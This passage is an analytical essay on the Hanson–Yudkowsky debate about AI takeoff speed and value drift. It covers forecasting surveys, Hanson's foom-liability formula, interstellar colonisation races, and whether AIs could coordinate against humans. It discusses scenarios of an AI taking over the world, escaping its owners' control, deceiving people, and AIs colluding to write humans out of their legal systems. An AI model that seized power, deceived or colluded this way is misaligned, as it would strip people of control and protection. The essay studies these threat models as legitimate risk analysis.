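These arguments don't justify keeping our present values. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that values could drift until they are worthless, but also that society might preserve the values of the early twenty-first century and miss the progress that reflection would bring. They add that people might become so anxious about moral error that they damage freedom and openness. Someone who accepts all this has a reason to fear a local takeoff even if the winner shares her values, because those values are probably mistaken too.

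A future can score low without being bleak. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse cautions against imagining a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one as barren. Today's world without any pain might also achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could. Two people could therefore give a drifted future the same score, yet one might call it wonderful and the other nearly worthless.

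### Hanson's challenge about human descendants

If small differences in values are so dangerous, it is hard to see why only AIs should worry us. Hanson says that people who fear AI are treating it as an alien "other". As Carlsmith reconstructs the argument in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024), people fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill and rob, and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless. On this argument, neither belief is true, so the extra fear is just partiality towards our own group.

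Carlsmith thinks Hanson has not done enough to show that AIs will be like us. AIs may not have values much like ours, even though developers will train them to fit into the human economy. We also can't assume that laws will still protect people once AIs have most of the hard power. Carlsmith is more interested in Hanson's expectation that human values will drift just as far without AI, through competition, chance and new technology rather than reflection.

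If Hanson is right, our human descendants' values will drift so far that the world they create is worthless by our standards. Carlsmith answers that anyone who cares about the future would then have a reason to seek more control over it. Hanson compares AIs to our descendants to calm people's fear of AIs, but a consistent person could just as well start to fear her own descendants.

She would not have to freeze today's values, because she could allow changes she would endorse on reflection. Carlsmith also denies that influencing which people come to exist is a kind of brainwashing. If a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, and you divert it towards one that will create Bill, you have not tampered with Sally's mind.

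Hanson asks whether we are glad that the ancient Greeks did not make us more like them. Carlsmith thinks this is a poor test, because almost everyone is glad to have the values they have. Even beings who wanted as much suffering as possible would be glad that nobody had stopped them from existing. He would rather ask whether the Greeks themselves would be glad of how values changed, if they could think it through. Aristotle might come to see that slavery was wrong and be pleased that later generations had abolished it.

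This reassuring answer is hard to combine with Hanson's view that reason has had little to do with how values change. If the Greeks would still be horrified by our values after careful reflection, their failure to control those values was a mistake by their own standards, and it isn't clear why we should follow their example.

Carlsmith is still uneasy about controlling what later people value, and the argument about powerful minds makes him more uneasy because it applies to humans as well. Someone who took it far enough would trust nobody else with the future, and might not even trust herself after a book had slightly changed her mind. Carlsmith does not attribute this view to Yudkowsky, and he expects many people with such power would do far better than paperclips. He suspects much of the trouble comes from imagining one agent in charge of everything. People already live among others they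 would not want as dictators of the universe, and they rely partly on checks and balances to prevent anyone from gaining that kind of power.

How much value drift someone tolerates may depend on the takeoff they expect. A neighbour with odd values might be harmless if a constitution limits their power, but frightening if nothing does. Carlsmith adds that dividing power is not enough, because people who care about good things need enough power to protect themselves. One of his readers objected that if every powerful newcomer with different values made us worse off, ordinary population growth would too. Another pointed out that clever people have not formed a coalition against everyone else, and doubted that AIs would.

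In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith separates the fear that AIs will kill people and take their property from the fear that AIs' values will steer the future. Clippy is an imaginary AI that wants only paperclips. Carlsmith imagines kind, law-abiding humans whose favourite activity is making paperclips. They are so productive that they gradually become the most powerful group without cheating anyone. Everyone else keeps a large, secure territory, but most of the universe's resources go into paperclips.

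Carlsmith would consider this a catastrophic waste. But he thinks that it is much more like losing a race to settle empty land than like being invaded, and that it doesn't justify the violence people may use against an invader. So someone can tolerate very little drift and still refuse to prevent it by force.

The length of a takeoff might also change who has a right to a say in the future. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition would consult all of humanity. Carlsmith thinks that if intelligent AIs with moral status already exist when somebody decides whom to consult, fairness plausibly requires including them, even if their values differ from ours. A takeoff of several decades might produce billions of such AIs before then, while a weekend-long one might produce none. A new takeoff forecast could therefore change how much drift a person thinks it is fair to prevent, even if she dislikes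 drift as much as before.

### Whether the two views go together in people

The two views might also go together because a third belief influences both. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about whether an AI's abilities would come mainly from its architecture or from accumulated content. The answer bears on how local a takeoff would be and on how much of human culture an AI would inherit, which could in turn affect a person's attitude to value drift.

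*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, summarises the Forecasting Research Institute study *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In spring 2023 the institute brought together eleven people who were concerned about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records). The participants read, argued and made forecasts for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

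At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.1%. By the end, these figures were 20% and 0.12%. Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably does not explain why their estimates remained so far apart.

The concerned participants expected AI to far surpass humans sooner than the sceptics did, and thought AI systems would more often develop goals that might lead to human extinction. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Yet almost everyone expected AI to outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 88% among the concerned participants and 90% among the sceptics.

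The way the institute chose participants could have produced this pattern even if the two views are unrelated. Suppose that in a population of 400, 100 people both expect a sudden takeoff and are intolerant of drift, 100 hold only the first view, 100 hold only the second, and 100 hold neither. The views are uncorrelated in this population. Those who hold both will be the most worried about AI, and those who hold neither will be the least worried. A study that recruits only from these two groups will find a perfect correlation.

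The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance that AI would cause human extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the median sceptic gave 30%. So people who expect slow change can be almost as pessimistic about where it leads. But the question did not cover drift that does not harm humans, and participants could have feared these outcomes whatever they thought of AIs' values.

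Temperament and peers may matter too. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world changes slowly, while the concerned participants gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. Both groups would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a separate online study in which more agreeable, less neurotic and less lonely people tended to view AI's large-scale effects more favourably. If temperament also affects forecasts, it could link takeoff beliefs to drift attitudes even if neither influences the other.

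Larger surveys have asked about takeoff and about outcomes. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). They asked about the argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. The median respondent also gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at every profession within two years of matching them at every task, and a 60% chance within thirty years.

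In the same survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from such AI were more likely than bad ones. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. These answers don't show how respondents felt about drift. Someone who expected happy AIs to replace us might call the outcome extremely good or as bad as extinction, depending on her values.

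Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked questions closer to the belief part of a drift attitude. In February and March 2025 they surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise about computer systems that are capable of subjective experience. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that someone would create such a system by 2030, and 50% by 2050. When asked to assume that the first was a machine-learning system built by 2040, the median respondent estimated that within five years such minds would together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans. Respondents disagreed about whether these minds' lives would be good on balance, leaning slightly towards yes. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who consider the subject important. They did not ask whether a future run by such minds would be worth having if the minds wanted different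 things from us.

The number of people who would welcome AI successors is even harder to estimate. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium about creating a "worthy successor". One speaker, former congressman Brad Carson, said he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing, so even attending such an event is poor evidence that someone would welcome AI successors.

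No survey seems to have asked the same people how sudden and local they expect takeoff to be, and also how much value they think would survive a change in values. A survey of about 200 people would have an 80% chance of detecting a modest correlation of 0.2. A survey of 22 people, even if they were randomly sampled, would have a similar chance only if the correlation were nearly 0.6.

### Forecasts and progress in 2026

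One measure of AI progress, from the testing organisation METR, is the length of software task, in hours of expert human work, that a model completes 80% of the time. It stood at 1.5 hours in April 2026. In a survey that spring, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year and eight hours by 2030. The median superforecaster expected eight hours by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037.

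The experts' forecast for 2026 implies a doubling about every seven months. At that pace the measure would pass eight hours in autumn 2027, so the median expert seems to have expected progress to slow.

Another Forecasting Research Institute survey, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, suggests that such forecasts may be too cautious. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 33% of the problems on a hard programming test by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved that share of one set of the problems soon after the survey closed.

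Faster progress than experts expected makes a very gradual takeoff look less likely, but it is weak evidence for a local one. Even if the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every four months, a project six months ahead of its rivals could handle tasks only about three times as long as theirs. That is a large lead, but far from enough to overpower everyone. Task-length tests also don't measure how quickly rivals can copy an advance, which matters more to whether a takeoff is local.

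There is little evidence that people who change their forecasts also change their attitude to drift. In 2022, AI researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2060. In 2023, they moved that date to 2047. But the median answers that Grace and colleagues received about an intelligence explosion were almost the same as in 2016, except that the chance of vastly superhuman AI within thirty years had risen from 50% to 60%. Researchers can therefore change their views on when AI will arrive without much changing their views on takeoff, let alone on values.

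Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group in which half expected such AI by 2030 and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance of extremely bad results. Its members were mostly young AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community, so they may have picked up both beliefs from the same people. According to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a slight majority of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected, and more were concerned than excited. Seven in ten thought AI would cut jobs, which could explain much of the concern even if they never considered what later minds will value.

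Yudkowsky's reversal in 2002 is the best-documented change of attitude, and his forecast hardly changed with it. Evidence on whether a changed forecast affects attitudes to drift would come from people who revised their forecasts sharply and then said whether they felt differently about drift. The Forecasting Research Institute could look for such people by adding a question about drift to its surveys and asking the same forecasters again as they revise their timelines.

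## Would Hanson have changed his advice if he expected a sudden takeover?

Hanson has never sharply revised his forecast, so we can't see what a revision would do to his other views. But we can ask what he would have advised in 2008 if he had shared Yudkowsky's forecast and kept his own values and other beliefs. If he would still have recommended leaving AI to insurers and courts while expecting one machine to overpower everybody, his doubts about foom could hardly have been the main reason for his advice.

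Running the test on a real person usually takes guesswork. But Yudkowsky put the question to Hanson directly, and Hanson answered it.

### Asking for a line of retreat

Yudkowsky used "line of retreat" to mean a plan for what you would do if something you strongly resist believing turned out to be true. Without one, people may reject good evidence because they can't bear what it implies. In "Singletons Rule OK", a post of 30 November 2008, he asked whether Hanson could picture what he would do if AI were a winner-take-all technology, even if Hanson thought that unlikely. He suspected that Hanson might think a benevolent superintelligence was impossible, and would therefore hear every argument for a local takeoff as an argument that everything was doomed.

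Six days later, Yudkowsky's *Is That Your True Rejection?* described people who cited his lack of a PhD when dismissing his ideas about superintelligence. He doubted that getting one would change their minds. The reason someone gives for rejecting a claim may not be her actual reason, and we can check by imagining that the stated reason no longer applies. Hanson's stated reason for rejecting Yudkowsky's advice was that foom was very unlikely.

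The first commenter under *Is That Your True Rejection?*, apparently Hanson, pointed out that there need not be one true objection, because several factors can contribute to an estimate. This complicates the test, because someone who turns down a job over low pay and a long commute might still refuse it if the pay were better, even though pay was one of her real reasons.

Yudkowsky did not think that his and Hanson's real values strongly conflicted. On 8 December he guessed that they disagreed because Hanson treated AIs as sealed boxes, much like human workers but cheaper and more numerous, while Yudkowsky looked at what was inside the box. If he was right, their disagreement was about how minds work.

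### What Hanson said he would do

Hanson had provoked the request the day before with "Total Tech Wars". He argued that people can describe any new technology as a war, since some will gain more from it than others, and that describing it this way can turn it into one. If a powerful group believes that its rivals want total victory, it will stop cooperating, and the rivals will have to do the same. He wanted developers to seek ordinary profits and come to depend on one another. But he accepted that someone might have to treat a technology as a total war if they had enough evidence that powerful others saw it that way.

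Yudkowsky replied that expecting a war can cause one only when technological progress is somewhat steep, because only then does the outcome depend on whether projects share or keep secrets. If progress is smooth, nobody can take everything, even if all the projects keep secrets. If it is somewhat steep, a secretive project can pull ahead through compound growth, but sharing prevents this. If it contains cliffs, one project will eventually make a discovery that lets it take over the world, even if everyone had shared everything until then. Yudkowsky thought progress in nanotechnology was probably somewhat steep, but that AI had cliffs.

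Yudkowsky added that an unfriendly AI with a decisive lead would take over the universe, because it might gain 1,000 units of whatever it wanted that way and only 10 by trading. Hanson agreed that an AI which saw itself in a total war would fight, but complained that Yudkowsky had not defined "unfriendly".

When Yudkowsky asked Hanson what he would do if he expected a sudden takeover, Hanson said that if he knew he was in a total war, he would fight. He would try to win or, failing that, to make "those who most share my values" win. Yudkowsky thought this was hardly a plan. He compared it to a theist saying that if there were no God, he would try to ignore the void in his heart. He wanted Hanson to look for a way to avoid the war, perhaps by supporting regulations that slowed AI down while people enhanced human intelligence.

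Hanson gave a fuller answer in "Stuck In Throat", also from 30 November. His summary of Yudkowsky's position describes a foom that takes less than a week and produces an AI that nobody can control, with goals that nobody could have inferred while it was weak. It ends with the conclusion that if nobody can stop everyone else from trying to build such an AI, "the only reasonable strategy" is to try to be first with a friendly one.

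Hanson said that he did not disagree with Yudkowsky's last paragraph but found the earlier ones hard to accept. He therefore accepted that Yudkowsky's advice followed from his premises. In a later comment, Hanson apologised for his language about war and said that, given these assumptions, he "might well join your coalition".

A week later, in "Wrapping Up", Hanson warned that most people who thought a plan to build a world-conquering AI could succeed would see the plan as an act of war, however kind its makers said the AI would be. He added in brackets that if Yudkowsky were sure, he should push ahead anyway.

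These answers are good evidence that Hanson's advice depended on his forecast. He never says in them that a takeover by a strange mind would be fine because values always change, which would have been the obvious reply if his tolerance of value drift had been enough to produce his advice.

A forecast can change how much shared values matter to someone whose own values stay the same. When Hanson expected many parties to share power, he told people to seek peace and worry less about whether others shared their values. In a total war, he would back whoever shared his own values most. His forecast and his attitude to values were therefore not practically independent by the definition used earlier.

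About two and a half years later, at Jane Street, Hanson said there was a chance Yudkowsky was right, that somebody ought to be working on it, and that "my only dispute is the perceptions of probability". He granted that a box far smarter than any million people would be a problem. He thought the scenario got too much attention because it made such an attractive story, like a villain on a private island inventing everything by himself.

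### What else he was granting

Hanson granted much more than Yudkowsky's view of takeoff speed, because the position he summarised also included an AI whose goals nobody could know without a careful proof. Yudkowsky believed this for reasons that had little to do with how long a takeoff would last. Hanson was therefore saying what he would do if he accepted several of Yudkowsky's beliefs at once, while the test requires changing only his belief about speed.

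If Hanson had accepted the sudden takeover but still expected AIs to inherit much of human culture, he might have been less worried about who won. In "Wrapping Up" he thought Yudkowsky's scenario would be less of a concern with ems, partly because developers could model AIs on them and match human values more reliably. He also asked why AIs that nobody had designed to be friendly should turn out to be "really genuinely selfish". We don't know how he would have answered if Yudkowsky had asked about a sudden takeover by a fairly humanlike mind.

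He would still have had reason to change some of his advice. Hanson's essay *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017) explains why he normally leaves the control of AIs to their owners. Most firms, cities and nations are more powerful than most individuals, and in his view smarter too, yet people outside them mostly keep them in check without knowing their motives. Outsiders can sue a rogue firm, refuse to deal with it, shun its managers or vote for a government that will restrain it. If a small system became more powerful than the rest of the world combined, these checks might all fail, and safety would depend more on starting with a safe design. This argument assumes only that nobody could stop the system if it were hostile.

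Expecting a fast but dispersed takeoff would have changed Hanson's advice very little, because he already expected one. In the 2017 essay, he wrote that it isn't enough to believe that machines will become much smarter than people, that this will happen soon, or that the whole world will then grow much faster. He argued that a sudden takeover also requires a team that begins small to outpace everyone else, including similar teams.

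A member of the Jane Street audience asked whether a local takeoff would be more likely if AI took less time to go from a tenth of human ability to ten times human ability. Hanson agreed that it would, if all other speeds stayed the same. But he wanted to compare the speed of AI progress with the pace of everything else, since a year is a long time in an economy that doubles every month.

Hanson's advice might also have depended on who else expected a sudden takeover. "Stuck In Throat" makes being first the only reasonable strategy *if* nobody can prevent other attempts. In "Wrapping Up", Hanson wrote that if most of the world, including most AI researchers, agreed with Yudkowsky, governments would probably regulate AI as severely as nuclear weapons. So he might have joined a project to build Friendly AI if he alone had accepted foom, but he might have supported strict controls on all such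 projects, including Yudkowsky's, if everybody had accepted it.

It would be hard to change this forecast without changing Hanson's other beliefs. During the debate he reposted parts of his 1999 essay *Dreams of Autarky*. It argues that people who imagine the future keep overestimating how self-sufficient things will be, including space colonies, factories that could make anything, and software that could think without help from the rest of the economy. He suspected that they were picturing the small tribes in which humans evolved. He gave as another example a small group that outgrows the world using only its own discoveries. Someone who came to expect such a group might also lose some confidence in trade and mutual dependence, which support Hanson's advice in other ways.

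### Ten per cent and certainty

Hanson's 2008 answers were about a scenario he had agreed to take as given. Adopting Yudkowsky's forecast would only have required him to consider that scenario more likely. Hanson put its probability at under 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it at 10% or more. If Hanson had raised his own estimate to 10%, he would still have seen a 90% chance that the scenario would never happen.

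Hanson did not say what he would do at 10%, and his concessions don't settle it. He wrote that Yudkowsky should go ahead if *sure*. In a comment on "Singletons Rule OK", he compared an AI project that plans a takeover to a person who is about to step on an ant. If the person has badly underestimated how the ant can retaliate, showing his intention could bring him great harm. At 10%, a project that announced such a plan would still have a 90% chance of starting a serious conflict for nothing. In the earlier worked example, the tolerant adviser preferred law to control until the chance passed one in six, although those numbers were invented.

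Research is different because it costs little and provokes nobody. According to AI Impacts, Hanson thinks futurists should study scenarios roughly in proportion to how likely they are, with some extra weight for extreme consequences. If a thousand people were studying the future, then under this rule about ten of them would study a scenario with a 1% chance and a hundred would study one with a 10% chance, before adding the extra weight. Adopting Yudkowsky's figure would therefore have made Hanson recommend about ten times as much work on the problem, but he still would not have recommended that almost everyone work on it.

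A 10% chance of a sudden takeover would probably not be enough to persuade Hanson that AI should be slowed down. In 2023 he criticised people who argue that even a tiny risk of the nightmare scenario could justify large cuts in AI progress. He thought they were assuming that the same progress would still arrive, only later. He feared that progress is fragile and that regulation might end it, as he believes happened with most of the potential of nuclear power. Someone who doubts that a delay would be temporary thinks much more could be lost, so the risk has to be larger before a delay seems worthwhile.

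### When to begin

The forecast also affects Hanson's advice to wait. He told AI Impacts in 2019 that Yudkowsky's argument for starting early was "perfectly plausible" given the scenario of a sudden takeover. If a takeover happens at one place and moment, and nobody can influence it afterwards, people have to do the work beforehand, and if they also can't predict the moment, they have to begin now.

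He explained this with lumpiness, the degree to which progress comes in a few large jumps instead of many small steps. Suppose the average forecast for human-level AI is two centuries away. If AI could arrive in a single jump at any time, the chance is about one in 200 each year, or nearly 5% over the next decade. Hanson said that half a per cent a year is pretty high and that people had better do something. But if AI comes from thousands of small steps, it might arrive 10% earlier or later than expected, between 180 and 220 years from now. The chance of it arriving in the next decade is then close to zero, though the average date is the same.

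Hanson would have given up his advice to wait if he had expected one big jump, even without expecting AI any sooner on average. He doubts such a jump will happen because most innovation has come from small improvements. He pointed out that the speed and efficiency of the best locomotives improved fairly smoothly, and that a few famous papers account for only a small part of the citations in every field. He said examples of large innovations that transformed a system's performance could change his mind.

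Hanson made the connection more directly in his 2017 essay. He wrote that society, as opposed to particular projects, has two main reasons to worry about AI risk now. One is foom, and the other is an ambition for the present generation to tightly control all future ones. He thought achieving such control was a very hard problem and "not obviously worth solving". Someone who lacks that ambition and thinks foom is unlikely could therefore see much less value in working on AI risk.

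Hanson's advice depends on both his forecast and his attitude to value drift. If he had expected foom, he would have had a reason to want early work whatever he thought about future generations. If he had kept his forecast but been horrified by value drift, he would also have had a reason to want it, though he might still have thought the problem too hard. In August 2017 he ran a Twitter poll that offered three reasons for making AI risk a priority: one AI taking over, values drifting to bad ones by default, and the collapse of property rights.

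### Foom liability

In *Foom Liability* (2023), Hanson wrote that he disliked policies that depend on his or anyone else's estimate of the risk. He proposed one meant to help a lot if foom was likely and cost little if it wasn't.

The proposal extends his earlier comparison between AI developers and owners of dangerous dogs. In ordinary car accidents, drivers owe damages only if they were careless. With dynamite or pet tigers, courts find it hard to say how much care is enough, so owners owe damages whenever someone gets hurt. Hanson wanted this strict standard for certain harms involving AI, together with compulsory insurance and extra damages for accidents that resembled the beginning of a foom. The amount owed would be

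*D* = (*M* + *H*) · *Fᴺ*.

Here *H* is the harm to the victims, *M* is a fixed positive amount, and *F* is a multiplier greater than one. *N* counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm. Seven are things the AI might have been doing: improving itself, acting as an agent, working across a wide range of tasks, deceiving people on purpose, changing its values greatly, fighting its owners for control of itself, and stealing from others. The eighth is that its owners monitored it negligently.

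Suppose that *M* is $1 million, *F* is 3, and an AI does $9 million of damage. If none of the conditions applies, its owners owe $10 million. If three apply, because the AI was an agent that deceived people and stole, they owe $270 million. If seven apply, they owe nearly $22 billion. Nobody could collect after a takeover that killed everyone, so the policy relies on making owners pay for near misses. Hanson expected many near misses for every complete disaster, and thought that owners who tried to avoid them would also make a complete disaster less likely.

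Yudkowsky replied that he could see this helping if governments enforced it worldwide. This is a rare case of the two men seeing merit in the same policy while still disagreeing just as much about the forecast. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has made a related proposal to change the law so that people could sue AI companies over disasters that were nearly catastrophic. He compared it with Hanson's in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024).

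But the policy depends on the forecast more than Hanson suggests. Suppose a project has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. If it also has a 10% chance of a near miss that would cost $20 billion, its owners face an expected bill of $2 billion and have a strong reason to be careful. If near misses are no more likely than the catastrophe, the expected bill is only $20 million. An AI that becomes unstoppable within hours has little time to fail in public, so near misses are probably rarest, and the policy weakest, in the very sudden takeoff that most worries Yudkowsky.

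People would also have to choose *M* and *F*. Hanson hoped they could agree on the policy and then argue only about these numbers, but someone who thinks foom is likely will want much higher ones. *Foom Liability*, a 2023 response with the same title, describes a first impression that the rule amounted to a nearly total ban on advanced AI, but concludes that it would be a modest improvement on any likely pause or ban. It recommends that the most ambitious laboratories insure themselves against roughly $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. If insurers saw a one-in-100,000 chance of paying out $50 billion, a fair premium would be $500,000. If they saw a one-in-100 chance, it would be $500 million. Laboratories would have to pay a premium based on the insurers' forecast even if that forecast was wrong.

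### The 2024 debate and after

Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, argued with Hanson for two hours in 2024, hoping to continue the 2008 debate. In *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, he describes the same test as this section when he says that he looks for the "crux" of a disagreement, a belief that would change a person's conclusion if it changed.

Shapira concluded that he could worry Hanson only by changing how Hanson measures AI progress. Hanson tracked how much human work AI had replaced, and he inferred from that trend that human-level AI might take a century. Shapira tracked how many kinds of problem AI could handle and how well. Hanson still expected growth to speed up suddenly, but across the whole economy. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects to forecasting from economic trends by making a comparison to a 100-megaton bomb. It argues that those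 trends would be useful only if the economy still existed ten years after the blast.

Hanson was less willing to reason within the hypothetical than he had been in 2008. One listener complained that when Shapira described a superhuman AI escaping its owners' control, Hanson answered that there would be billions of AIs, which would not be able to coordinate. This answer replaces Yudkowsky's scenario with Hanson's own. It is a fair reason to think Yudkowsky's scenario unlikely, but it doesn't show what Hanson would advise if that scenario happened.

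Hanson tests the concession even less in his later writing. His argument in his 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book relied partly on the assumption that people would have a long time to correct AIs, which a week-long takeover would rule out. In his 2026 essays on cultural drift, he recommends letting markets shape AIs. That advice assumes that many AIs will be competing for customers, and he has not said what he would recommend instead if one AI had already taken over.

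## Would Yudkowsky have changed his advice if he expected a gradual takeoff?

In "Singletons Rule OK", Yudkowsky asked Hanson for a line of retreat and gave his own, for a world in which minds could not improve themselves quickly enough to take over. In that world, he would have changed his plan but kept almost the same aims.

### His own line of retreat

Yudkowsky wrote that if AI could not foom, he would try to get uploads (ems) to set up a central "Constitutional operating system". A majority vote would control its master account, and the system would stop the uploads' descendants from wasting the universe in a race for resources. In comments that he and Hanson later printed, he added that if he believed a hard (sudden) takeoff was impossible, he would pursue human intelligence enhancement, uploading or AI that doesn't take off. He would also promote cryonics more heavily, presumably because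 more people would die before help arrived.

This is a large change in his advice. His main plan depended on one project solving the problem of Friendly AI before anyone else built a superintelligence. The fallback doesn't need that project, and many people could take part in it.

But an operating system that limits what every mind may do is still a singleton, even if everyone gets a vote. Yudkowsky wrote that any satisfactory outcome seemed to require either a singleton or at least some stable rules that held everywhere. He found the future without a singleton "obviously abhorrent". If many parties could attack one another, they would spend enormous resources on defence and deterrence. Nobody could stop cruelty in private. He imagined a serial killer's descendant owning a computer powered by a star, with a septillion captive minds inside it, and defending it against all rescuers.

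He pointed out that any future that successfully prohibits slavery or child abuse must have some way to stop people from doing certain things with their computing power. Someone who tolerates a lot of value drift could agree with this. Enforcing such a ban may not require a singleton, since many countries suppress slavery fairly well without a world government. But it is hard for them to stop slavery in another country that permits it, and a distant star system would be much harder to police.

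The fallback also allows more drift than his main plan. A majority of uploads might come to want things that nobody wants now, and the constitution would let them have those things. A minority might also become a majority by copying themselves, without persuading anyone. If 1% of the voters doubled their number every month and nobody else made copies, they would have a majority after seven months. The constitution would therefore have to control copying from the start. Yudkowsky didn't go into these details, and his "or something like that" suggests he had not settled on a design.

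### Two papers about the frontier

Yudkowsky's fear of a race for resources came from Hanson's own work. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson asked how colonists would behave after spreading between the stars for a very long time. He assumed nobody could enforce property rights in unsettled places, so each place would go to whoever arrived first. He also assumed colonists would want different things and be free to pursue them.

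Suppose that a colony waits *s* years at a star and then launches *N* ships, which he calls seeds, to travel a distance *x* at speed *v*. Ignoring the time needed to stop, the time between generations is

*T* = *s* + *x*/*v*.

If only one seed in *A* survives the journey, each colony founds *N*/*A* new ones. The colonists at the leading edge will be those whose choices give the highest average speed, *x*/*T*, while keeping *N*/*A* at least 1. At that maximum, *N*/*A* is exactly 1, because if it were higher, some colonists could launch fewer seeds a little sooner, still replace themselves and pull ahead. So on average only one seed from each colony survives to found another, however quickly the colonies grow.

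A hypothetical example with two groups of colonists shows why the more patient group falls behind. Both travel at half the speed of light between stars ten light-years apart, so each trip takes twenty years. The first group stays at each star for twenty years, just long enough to build the next ships. The second stays for eighty years and also builds a pleasant place to live. Including these stops, the first group averages a quarter of the speed of light and the second a tenth. After 10,000 years, the first has travelled 2,500 light-years and the second 1,000. The second group keeps arriving at stars that the first has already stripped. This would happen even if 99% of the original colonists had belonged to the second group.

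*The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) described what life might be like near a colonization frontier a million years from now. Colonists would spend little on luxuries, because anyone who spent more would fall behind. They would use up whatever helped them grow quickly, then move on. The regions behind them might look like a forest after a fire, with the kindling gone and the slow-burning trunks still standing.

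Yudkowsky saw this as futile because it mostly wasted a universe that could have been full of "happy, safe agents having complex fun". Hanson's chapter is less bleak. He wrote that the colonists could still find value and happiness in their lives, and that a few who chose to stay put could later fill the abandoned regions with lively settlements. He also assumed that conquering even a moderately developed settlement would take more resources than the settlement was worth. This fits poorly with Yudkowsky's picture of everyone devoting huge resources to defence, although Hanson allowed that weapons able to destroy a distant settlement might take few resources to build.

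He gave at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5% of our descendants. These lower bounds make the frontier a serious possibility but not a confident forecast. He said he was neither praising nor criticising this future, and that whether it attracted or repelled him had to depend on the realistic alternatives.

Neither paper's argument depends on how quickly AI takes off. In the 2008 chapter, the crucial period begins when competitive interstellar colonisation first becomes possible. Once enough colonists with different aims are moving away fast enough, nobody behind them can catch or punish them. Preventing the race therefore requires an authority in place by then. A slow takeoff might give people more time to create one, but it would not remove Yudkowsky's reason for wanting it.

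### Many AIs and one legal system

The fallback plan puts uploaded humans in charge. Yudkowsky was much more worried about a dispersed takeoff by AIs. When Hanson argued in "Wrapping Up" that no AI project would get far ahead of the others, Yudkowsky replied that it was much harder to argue that the AIs *as a group* would not get far ahead of people. He called humans "statue-slow"; an AI that thought a million times faster than a person would experience nearly twelve days for every second of ours. If AIs had no built-in concern for sentient life, he thought, they would all gain by writing humans out of the system and could easily agree to do it.

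The two men had different explanations of why strangers keep their agreements. Yudkowsky attributed much of this to evolved feelings such as honour. Without them, he thought, the economy would collapse or need vastly more policing. Police in some failed states routinely stop buses and take bribes from the passengers, but he thought completely selfish police would shoot the passengers and take everything, unless they expected to collect more bribes from them later.

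Hanson answered that most economists would disagree. Selfish people would find it harder to cooperate locally, where evolved feelings help, but just as easy to cooperate on a large scale, because that depends on institutions. This was the basis of his claim that AIs would not risk those institutions by turning on humans.

Hanson developed this in "Are AIs Homo Economicus?", named after the rational, self-interested person of economic theory. By default, economists assume that people are selfish, live forever, know everything and perfectly enforce every deal. Hanson found it odd that Yudkowsky accused such models of assuming too much humanity, since critics usually complain that they assume too little. He wrote that, to a first approximation, economists can't tell whether the agents in their models are AIs or humans. He suspected that Yudkowsky feared even a dispersed takeoff because Yudkowsky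 underestimated how well selfish creatures can cooperate.

Yudkowsky replied that Hanson had this backwards. His remark about selfishness was about creatures with human attention spans, who can't watch everyone who might betray them. An AI, he argued, could monitor all its investments at once and read the source code of its advisers. He feared a dispersed takeoff because AIs would have no trouble coordinating to cut humans out of their legal systems.

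This answer makes it very unlikely that a forecast of dispersed takeoff alone would have reassured Yudkowsky, and it shows that much of the remaining disagreement was factual. Both men expected that AIs could keep agreements with one another. Yudkowsky thought AIs could easily make an agreement that left humans out, while Hanson thought that doing so would endanger the agreements AIs themselves relied on. In principle, finding out whether AIs can reliably commit to robbing only one group could have settled this without either man changing his values.

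Yudkowsky's two fears are in some tension. He feared that many parties racing for the stars would be unable to agree to stop wasting resources, but also that many AIs in a dispersed takeoff would agree so easily that they could disinherit humanity. AIs that could read each other's code might also agree not to strip every star they reached. Both fears can still be reasonable, because the colonists in the race may be thousands of light-years apart, and he didn't claim that every future without a singleton would go wrong in both ways. But if AIs coordinate as well as he expected, waste can't be his main objection to a dispersed takeoff, and he has to rely more on the claim that the AIs would use their resources for things of no value.

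James Miller suggested in a comment that Hanson was saying no group would dominate after the first ems arrived, while Yudkowsky was talking about the time after an intelligence explosion. If the two events were far apart, both men could be right. That might reconcile their forecasts about who gets ahead, but Hanson also expected the law to protect people who could no longer keep up, and Yudkowsky did not.

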